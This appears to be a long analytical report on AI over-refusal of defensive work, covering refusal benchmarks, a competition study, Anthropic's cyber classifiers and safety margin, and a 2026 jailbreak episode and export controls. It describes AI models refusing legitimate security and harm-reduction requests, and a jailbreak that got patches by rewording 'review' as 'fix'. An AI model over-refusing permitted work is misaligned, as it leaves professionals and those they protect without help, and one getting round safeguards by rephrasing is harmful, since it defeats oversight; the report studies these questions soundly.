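# Who bears the cost when AI models refuse defensive work

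## What is over-refusal, and which professions does it touch?

Over-refusal is an AI model's refusal of a legitimate request. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn down requests that could help someone do harm. People who work to prevent harm run into over-refusal because their jobs require them to ask about it. For example, a model may treat it as a threat when a security analyst asks how a computer virus spreads, or when an overdose-prevention worker asks which drugs stop a person's breathing when taken together.

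Developers have a decent reason to make their models refuse some requests. Doctors know how to poison people, and bridge engineers know where to place explosives to destroy a bridge. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that doctors rarely murder people because their years of training also instil a moral code. A chatbot can give someone the same knowledge without that training. But doctors and engineers use chatbots too, and their questions look much like anyone else's.

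Suppose malware has got onto an office computer. It can survive a restart by adding an entry to the "run keys" in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The entry names a program that Windows starts whenever the user logs in. Security people call this persistence, which MITRE, an American non-profit with a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines as keeping access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. An attacker might ask a model, "How does a program use a run key to start again after a reboot?" An analyst who has found a strange entry and wants it gone before tomorrow morning might ask the same question about "this program" instead of "a program". The attacker could also write "this program", so the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

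*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests from a student cyber-defence competition, gives almost the same example and concludes that the content of such a question doesn't reveal which of the two is asking. Either the analyst or the attacker could add an explanation, and the attacker has every reason to lie. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how little a model can learn from such an explanation. They gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them, and wipe the activity logs. Only the preamble differed, yet all three models refused one version and complied with the other. An attacker can leave any mention of bad intentions out of the message.

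### What counts as a refusal

A model can refuse in three ways. It can refuse openly, by saying "I can't help with that". It can deflect by changing the subject or recommending a professional, which is little help to users who are professionals themselves. Or it can give a degraded answer, which offers general guidance without the details needed to do the work. Degraded answers may be the most troublesome, since a user who doesn't already know the subject can't tell that anything is missing.

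Researchers define refusal differently, so their percentages aren't always comparable. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, counted a reply as a full refusal if it only offered an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Campbell and colleagues put all three forms into one total. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, classify a useful but trimmed answer as "bounded assistance" rather than refusal. They also count separately the cases in which the user gets no reply from the model because the provider blocked the request, often with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation.

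Over-refusal usually means that a model gives no helpful response even though a safe and plausible one is possible, a definition that comes from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. In statistical terms, a legitimate request that a safeguard wrongly treats as harmful is a false positive, and a harmful request that it lets through is a false negative. In the run-key case, a model that has only the text to judge by will make one of these errors, because it must either answer both people and help an attacker or refuse both and fail an analyst.

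In practice, at least for the models of 2024, there is a trade-off between refusing toxic requests and answering harmless ones. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often they rejected toxic requests and how often they rejected harmless ones (1 would mean identical rankings). Some developers now deliberately accept some refusals of harmless requests as a safety margin.

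Knowledge or a task is dual-use when it serves both harmful and protective ends. Almost anything fits a loose reading of that definition, so *Blind Refusal* (2026) counts something as dual-use only if someone could extract the dangerous part of a helpful answer and use it for harm in a completely different setting. Dual use also comes in degrees, which *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an old flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. An analysis of the flaw explains which function mishandles an error. A proof of concept makes PHP crash, which shows the bug is real but gives an attacker little else. An exploit opens a remote command line on the server.

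Most people would let a model write the analysis, and many would object to it writing the exploit. Requests between the two are hard to judge, even for specialists. Saebo and colleagues gave three security experts detailed written guidelines and had them score each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would get an attacker. Two experts gave the same score only about half the time, and in more than one in six comparisons, one rated the proof of concept safe and the other rated it risky. If experts with guidelines disagree that often, nobody should expect a model to sort every request correctly.

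### Four professions that handle harmful material

In this report, a defensive profession is one that exists to prevent, detect, investigate or reduce harm and has to handle harmful material or knowledge to do so. Four such professions matter most here.

Security teams handle malware and exploits when they take malicious programs apart, look for holes in their own systems and trace what an intruder did. Part of this work involves carrying out actual attacks. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. The team can later repeat the same controlled attack to check whether the repair works.

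Harm-reduction workers try to keep people who use drugs alive and well, whether or not those people stop. They staff needle exchanges, drug-checking services and helplines, and they need to know how much of a drug is too much, what not to mix and how long to wait. This knowledge may not be dual-use in the strict sense. The drugs category in *Blind Refusal* covers making controlled substances and getting round pharmaceutical controls, which doesn't include questions about dangerous combinations. A model may still refuse those questions because of their topic.

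Content moderators decide what stays up on a platform. They work with hate, threats and sexual content, and they usually want a model to do routine tasks, such as translating a message, judging whether it is a threat, or sorting posts by severity. They already have the harmful text in front of them. The definition in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) fits this work best because it depends only on the task. Under that definition, refusing to translate a text or judge its sentiment is over-refusal, however vile the text is.

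Abuse investigators work for police forces, child-protection charities, helplines and the safety departments of technology companies. They read grooming conversations to recognise the pattern, study stalking tools to find them on a victim's phone, and handle evidence of child abuse. Unlike moderators, they work with some evidence that is illegal for almost anyone else to possess, so a developer can't simply relax the rules for everyone.

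Researchers have studied security far more than the other three professions, and much of what follows relies on that work. The results apply only partly to the other professions. A drug helpline has no equivalent of an exploit, and moderators seldom ask a model to produce anything dangerous.

### What a refusal costs, and who pays

In November 2026 a software engineer published a furious post on the developer blog ./techtipsy (2026). The engineer had asked Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. It found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could apply for an exemption, which meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any special terms on data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The other option was an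 older model that put up resistance of its own. This is one annoyed person's account, but it contains most of the costs that matter here:

- Lost time. In Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece from the threat researchers of the networking company Cisco, this is the main complaint: a refused analyst goes back to doing the job by hand. Trying again in the same conversation may not help. Yang and colleagues put ambiguous security questions to eight models and got full answers 75.3% of the time. When they inserted a made-up history in which the assistant had already refused the question, the figure fell to 57.8%.
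- Worse answers. According to InternetUA, people in the industry complain that the same request can bring a full answer one day, a cut-down one on another and a refusal on a third, even after the developer has vetted them.
- A switch to a weaker or riskier tool. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies now spread their products over several models and run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and use on their own machines. Refusals aren't the only motive. The technical director of Crowdfense, a firm that looks for software flaws, told InternetUA that it does this work on local systems so that the material never leaves the company.
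- Paperwork to gain access. Developers offer verified access, which relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. The wait may be shorter than the blogger feared: WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post from a technology supplier, mentions applicants who got approval within a business day.
- Harm to the third parties whom the defender protects, such as the customers whose data leaks or the child whom an investigator reaches too late.

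The last item is the most serious and the hardest to count, and it is the reason to distinguish the person who gets a refusal from the person it ultimately harms. The engineer got the refusal, but if the hole had stayed open and someone had found it, the product's users would have been harmed without ever knowing that a chatbot was involved. A helpline worker who gets a vague answer about two drugs loses a few minutes, but the caller may suffer much greater harm.

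Often, though, a refusal affects only the person at the keyboard. The run key is in MITRE's public catalogue, so an analyst can look it up in a couple of minutes if a model refuses to help. Some employers also pay for hardware and staff to run a model of their own. Cisco Talos argues that most organisations can't do this at short notice. If so, the same refusal hurts a small team more than a large one. Any assessment of refusals also has to count the people they protect. Someone is harmed when a model fails to refuse an attacker, and people who are spared because a model did refuse will never know it.

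### Early attempts to measure over-refusal

The first test sets are now mostly of historical interest. XSTest, from 2023, consists of 250 safe one-sentence questions, handwritten to resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that year, fully refused 38% of the safe questions under its original instructions and partly refused another 21.6%. In April 2024, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to security by measuring the false refusal rate, the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. Several models stayed below 15%, while CodeLlama-70B reached 70%. OR-Bench followed a month later with 80,000 prompts on violence, privacy, hate, sexual content and other subjects. A language model wrote harmful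 requests and reworded them into harmless ones, and three other models voted on which were safe. Cui and colleagues, who created OR-Bench, already considered XSTest too easy because newer models answered nearly all of it. None of the three sets contains requests that professionals made in their work. XSTest includes questions about killing time at the airport, a language model generated the OR-Bench prompts, and Bhatt and colleagues designed their questions to look suspicious.

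Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of ordinary requests produces very few refusals, so they had to create borderline ones. A model with a false refusal rate of 70% on such a set could refuse far less than 70% of what a security analyst asks in a day, or more if the analyst spends the day on malware.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six recent models through ten public test suites and found hardly any refusals left to detect in the classic over-refusal sets. Models still over-refuse on other tests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records refusals on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%, and some of the refused items were ordinary exam questions in anatomy and pharmacology. In CyberDualEval, five of the seven closed models (those available only through their developers)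 refused every risky request and also between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

Yang and colleagues found much less over-refusal with real questions from a security forum. Given 25 clearly benign questions, eight models answered fully in 199 of 200 cases. The two findings are compatible because "safe" means something different in each. The forum questions had an obviously innocent purpose, whereas the safe tasks in CyberDualEval include finding a vulnerability in a body of code and writing a harmless demonstration of it. Tasks like these make up a good part of a security team's work.

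## How do safeguards come to block legitimate work?

A chatbot's refusal to answer a security question may have little to do with the model itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. By the company's account, the model can refuse a request because of its training, but a safety classifier can also intervene, whatever the model would have answered. The request then either fails or goes to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

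### From training to fallback

Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests by rewarding it for refusing some requests and answering others. They can't cover every case, so the model has to generalise, and sometimes it generalises too far and refuses harmless requests. This is now rare on everyday subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model declined 0.01% of harmless but sensitive questions in seven languages when it ran without standing instructions, and 0.49% with the instructions it gets on Anthropic's chat site. The questions span Anthropic's entire usage policy, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model refuses a security team's everyday requests. And if Fable 5 passed a question to a weaker model that answered it, the test presumably didn't count that as a refusal.

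The cyber classifier works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a small detector, screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a separate language model trained for this job examines the conversation, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block it. To train the system, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most (jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards). It also added attacks from automated testers and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those make widespread abuse possible.

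Defenders run long agent tasks too, and a block can come late in one. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. These blocks were correct under Anthropic's rules, because it wants its classifier to block exploit-writing. But a team blocked by mistake at the same point loses whatever the agent was working on. Something like this happened to the engineer who wrote the furious blog post.

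The result of a block depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Through the API, which other companies use to build their products, the request fails by default and the reply includes a category of refusal, but the product's developer can switch on a fallback. Two security tools built on the same model may therefore respond differently to the same blocked question, one with an answer from Opus and the other with an error.

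Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a fallback as a far better experience than an outright refusal. How much better depends on the task. The system card compares Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted organisations. Given a description of a known flaw, Opus 4.8 reproduced it in 78.1% of cases and Mythos 5 in 83.8%. When the task was to write a working exploit for the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. A fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore makes little difference to a team reproducing a known flaw, but a team that needs a working exploit is much less likely to succeed. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes only for users with verified access.

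Anthropic also announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could look for patterns of misuse after the fact. This doesn't block any requests, but some companies can't accept it and so may be unable to use the models.

### The safety margin

Requests range from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between, and a classifier has to draw a line somewhere in that range. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately draws it on the benign side, so the classifier also blocks some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

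The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a prompt only slightly past the classifier allows only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were minor in this way.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, for two reasons. The model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill worth money to criminals, so the company expected determined attempts to get at it. Anthropic also wanted people to have the model's other abilities quickly, and a broad classifier takes less work than a precise one. The system card says the company put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and left precision for later. In effect, people with legitimate security questions faced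 more refusals so that everyone else could get the model early.

The safeguards did provide some protection. Anthropic gave an automated attacker a list of short offensive tasks to complete using its models, and let it rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up most or all cyber tasks at once. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a whole one. All these results are for the full set of safeguards, so they don't measure how much protection Anthropic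 would have lost with a narrower safety margin.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who use the model for work that doesn't involve security, such as spreadsheets, so the rate for a security analyst could be many times higher.

### Four categories of cyber use

Later that summer Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four categories.

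| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), exploit development, privilege escalation, persistence, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
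| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, research on the dark web, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The benign category includes the daily work of many defenders, such as incident response (tracing and removing an intruder) and malware reverse engineering (taking malicious programs apart). Anthropic sees little to no chance of abuse in either.

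Some defensive work falls into more than one category, though. Persistence is classed as high-risk and incident response as benign, so an analyst's question about how a strange run key survives a restart belongs to both. So does checking whether a flaw is real. Chris Anley pointed out that this usually means reproducing the attack, and writing an exploit is classed as high-risk dual use. Anthropic concedes that defenders also regularly use two prohibited techniques, defence evasion and data exfiltration, but it blocks both because they appear so often in real attacks and can do so much harm.

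Anthropic writes that in high-risk dual use, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that has only the conversation can't check either of these. When Fable 5 turns away a penetration tester, the policy is therefore working as intended, and a drop in what Anthropic counts as false positives may not help that tester.

Under Anthropic's policy, Fable 5 may look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, but it should refuse to look for ones they couldn't. This makes sense for attackers, because help they can get anywhere adds little to the danger. But it also prevents defenders from using Fable 5 to find the vulnerabilities that other models would miss. The limit will also change whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

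The list describes what Anthropic intends, but early experience didn't always match it. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that in initial testing Fable 5 had sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. His account is one expert's first impression and predates the list, but it fits the launch post, which describes the classifiers as reacting to requests "related to cybersecurity" and makes no exception for benign ones.

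### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

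Catching the last 10 malicious requests would barely change that percentage. What matters is how rare malice is and how often the classifier flags innocent people. If malicious requests were ten times as common, 83% of the blocked requests would still be legitimate. To get the share down to half at the original rate, the classifier could flag only about 0.1% of legitimate requests, a fiftieth of the assumed figure. (The 5% here has nothing to do with Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions", which counts whole sessions, includes correct blocks and covers biology and chemistry as well as security.)

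Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. Suppose defenders send 100,000 of the legitimate requests and get 80% of the wrongful blocks, because their questions look most like an attacker's. The classifier then refuses 40% of their legitimate requests and about 1% of everyone else's, so most users would think the safeguards worked well.

The classifier may still be worth using. Stopping 990 attacks could easily justify 49,950 interruptions if most of the interruptions last a few minutes and some of the attacks would have shut down a hospital. To judge whether it does, we have to estimate how much harm each missed attack and each blocked legitimate request does.

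### How suspicious is suspicious enough?

Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, given everything the classifier can see. Let H be the harm that a block averts if the request is malicious, and B the benefit that a block destroys if the request is legitimate. On average, blocking averts p × H and destroys (1 − p) × B. It pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p × (B + H) > B, so the developer should block whenever p is above the threshold

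p* = B / (B + H)

If an averted attack is worth 99 times as much as a lost answer (B = 1, H = 99), the threshold is 1%. A request with a 2% chance of being malicious is then worth blocking, even though 49 out of 50 such requests are legitimate. For the classifier in the example, blocking the whole group is better than blocking none of it, because it averts harm worth 990 × 99 = 98,010 and loses benefits worth 49,950. Letting the least suspicious requests in the group through might be better still.

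H is the harm that the block *averts*, which can be much less than the harm of the attack. If nine in ten attackers would get the same help somewhere else, H falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9%. A fallback lowers both B and H, because the defender and the attacker each still get some kind of answer.

The calculation so far counts each cost in full, whoever bears it, but a developer may feel only part of it. Third parties harmed by a refusal seldom trace the harm to a chatbot, so the developer loses a little goodwill at most. But when someone uses its model to attack a hospital, the news coverage names the developer. The table shows how the threshold changes if the developer feels only a tenth of one cost or the other. These figures are also illustrative.

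| What the developer feels | B | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs in full | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A tenth of the lost benefit, all of the harm | 0.1 | 99 | about 0.1% |
| All of the lost benefit, a tenth of the harm | 1 | 9.9 | about 9% |
| A tenth of each | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |

A threshold of 0.1% is extreme. In the example, 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, so a developer with this threshold would hardly care whether it blocked every request or none. No real developer goes that far, because its customers would leave. But the calculation shows how a company could refuse far too much by responding only to the costs it bears, without being careless or irrational.

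The third row is the reply to this argument, since the victims of misuse aren't the developer's customers either. A hospital that has to cancel operations after an attack may never have bought anything from the company whose model helped the attacker, and it would struggle to prove the connection. A developer that counts every lost subscription but only a fraction of such harm will block too little. If it discounts the harm from refusals and the harm from misuse equally, the errors cancel and it blocks the right amount by luck. Nobody knows the fractions, so the formula can't settle which of these descriptions fits a given company. But it does imply that anything that makes a missed jailbreak worse for the company itself would push it towards more refusals.

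### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's launch, a missed jailbreak led the US government to put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. The controls, in place by Friday evening, barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5.

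*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an account of the jailbreak from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known vulnerabilities. It refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could use the same request to find vulnerabilities, because a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it.

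Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix this and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence. Defenders need to ask a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test that confirms it works. The objection is hard to answer because a model that fixed vulnerabilities without revealing where they were would have to hide its changes from the person who asked for them.

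Anthropic then tested other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, H was close to zero for this behaviour, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could have got the same result from a model already on the market.

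Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories by Sunday evening, including executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, and Kahn reported about 100 the next day. The signatories complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Stamos told Axios that officials had apparently been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, which can give an intruder a blueprint but also help security teams understand what to protect. He said only the restricted Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks. The signatories weren't neutral, because they wanted their tools back, but they would also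 have to deal with the attacks if they were wrong.

The government's account differs. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the version given by David Sacks, a White House adviser. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly issued the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* quotes the worry that the models' cyber capabilities would be available "to people who shouldn't have them". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the affair by moving to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's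 side says that a phone call at one o'clock on Friday gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An official said that the administration had by then spent hours trying to persuade the company.

The tests on weaker models don't fully answer the government's concern. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't match Mythos's capabilities. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. The danger is that a bypass that works on easy tasks today will soon work on hard ones, with a much stronger model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a research non-profit, adds that Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release without safeguards. If people could easily get round those safeguards, the risk would be foreseeable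 and large enough that governments might well intervene if any other technology posed it.

The main disagreement is over whether a narrow jailbreak is a sign of a broad one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says it isn't. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, and that recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The UK institute's progress in a few days gives some basis for worrying that it is, and officials had to decide in about a day. But Amazon's report seems to have shown ordinary repair work, plus one demonstration that a weak model could match. The main evidence for this comes from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose, though the signatories of the letter had used the other models for similar work and reached the same conclusion. Anthropic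 and the signatories have the stronger argument about what the technique exposed.

Anthropic still changed the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Its own list of benign uses includes both debugging and fixing known flaws.

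Around the same time, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The first criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, the rating stops at zero, or "informational". The Amazon technique would rate at or near the bottom, based on Anthropic's own account of it. A company weighing only the harm to potential victims would have had little reason to close it in a way that hindered ordinary programmers.

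The threshold formula shows what had changed. Suppose an attacker can get the same help almost as easily elsewhere, so that blocking a malicious request averts 1 unit of harm, and blocking a legitimate one does 1 unit of harm to the user. The threshold is then 50%, meaning the developer should block only requests that are more likely malicious than not. If each malicious request it misses also does 98 units of harm to the developer, because it might bring another shutdown, the threshold falls to 1%, although the danger to the public is the same. These numbers are made up, but any added harm to the developer from misses lowers the threshold, and the people who wanted their code debugged had no say in the decision.

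Customers pushed for looser safeguards over the summer. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August by rewriting the rules for its biology classifier and retraining it. Security users had to wait for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, which reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

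## How often are security teams refused?

A security team can learn little from a 60% cut in interventions unless it knows how many there were before. The most detailed evidence on that is Campbell and colleagues' study of the student cyber-defence competition, but its models date from 2024. The evidence for 2026 comes mainly from Anthropic, which counts blocks across all its users, and from security professionals who describe their own experiences.

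### The competition study

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems while professional attackers try to break in. Campbell and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 conversations in which a defender asked a model one question and got one reply. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. The students asked because they needed the answers, often in the middle of an attack, so their questions are better evidence than ones researchers write to look suspicious.

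The models refused 291 questions, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. They were 43.8% for system hardening (closing off settings that an intruder could use), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

The researchers then searched the questions for eleven words that attackers use, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of the questions that contained one and 11.2% of those that didn't. The researchers also looked for signs that the student had permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side), "authorized" or the name of the competition. These seemed to backfire, as the models refused 21.8% of the questions that included one and 11.6% of those that didn't. They refused 50.0% of the questions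 that had both an attack word and a claim of authorisation.

To test the effect of the justifications, the researchers had a language model rewrite the questions without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that people trying to jailbreak it often pretend to be security researchers.

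### What counted as a refusal

Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list, such as "I'm unable to" or "against our policies". The list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which can also appear in helpful answers. A model that told a student exactly how to find potentially malicious programs on a server would have counted as refusing. Such wording is natural in answers about malware and hardening, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates. The software would also have counted a vague and useless answer as help if it contained none of the phrases.

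Three of the researchers read 200 replies to check the software. Its results matched their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it classified 50% of the replies as refusals, while the readers classified 35% that way. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds.

That doesn't quite follow. The percentages imply that the software flagged 100 of the 200 replies, of which 65 were real refusals, and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. But it flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 can't be an ordinary random sample. If the researchers picked half of them from the flagged replies and half from the rest, about 190 of the 291 flagged replies in the full set were real refusals, and the software missed about 105 among the remaining 2,099. That makes about 295 refusals, or 12.3%, nearly the same as the published figure. Because this estimate relies on only five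 observed misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%.

So 12.2% may be roughly right overall, even though a third of the replies it counts weren't refusals. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable, because the two errors may not cancel within each task. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's website, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and writes that degraded answers would push it higher. The paper doesn't support that reading, because the 12.2% already includes deflections and degraded answers, at least those that contained one of the phrases.

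### How many questions are behind each rate?

The paper gives percentages for the groups but no counts. The counts below are reconstructed as the whole numbers that best fit those percentages.

| Questions | Refusal rate | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% | roughly 29 of 133 |
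| Without a claim | 11.6% | roughly 262 of 2,257 |
| With an attack word but no claim | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |
| With both | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |

Only about 5% of the questions contained an attack word, and about 6% contained a claim of authorisation. The 50% refusal rate for questions with both seems to come from just ten questions. With five refusals out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the data don't show that claiming authorisation makes refusal more likely when a question already contains an attack word.

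The three models' rates average 12.1%, so each model probably handled about a third of the conversations, but it's unclear whether they all got the same questions. If they did, the set has only about 800 different questions, fewer than the table suggests, and the ten become three or four. Otherwise, some of the gap between Claude and Llama may come from what the students happened to ask each model.

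The association between attack words and refusals is solid, but the evidence that the words cause the refusals is weak. The questions with and without these words aren't matched pairs, although Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". One group is every question that happened to contain one of the eleven words, and the other is all the rest. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something riskier, on average, than a student who doesn't, so a model that responded only to the substance of a request would also refuse the first group more often. In an appendix, the researchers describe a test that removes the attack words and keeps the meaning. But the instruction printed there is for the rewriting model to *keep* those words and remove the claims of authorisation, and the researchers report no result for removing the words themselves.

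The rewriting experiment on authorisation is better evidence, because it compares versions of the same task. Still, the drop from 21.8% to 13.7% is about ten questions. If the researchers resubmitted only the questions a model had refused, as they describe, some of the drop would have happened anyway, because models' responses vary from one attempt to the next. A control group of refused questions, resubmitted with the authorisation claim intact, would have shown how much, but the paper doesn't include one.

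The one example in the appendix also doesn't clearly support the argument. For a competition try-out, a student asked Llama for a "sprayer", a program that would try default passwords on every web application on the network every five seconds. Llama refused, but complied when the rewritten request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead, which still suggests a contest. A password sprayer is also an attack tool, so many people would say that Llama was right to refuse.

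The list of authorisation signals is also loose. It includes "pentest" and "our network", which don't indicate permission, and "defender", which also appears in the name of Microsoft's antivirus program, Windows Defender. Students who defend Windows machines probably mention that program often. The researchers took care not to mistake PowerShell, an ordinary Windows tool, for the attack word "shell", but they describe no such precaution for "defender".

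Despite these limits, the study is useful, because every question came from a defender and the models refused about one in eleven even at the lowest plausible rate. But a few dozen questions are too few to support its claims about why the models refused.

### Why attack words matter and still predict little

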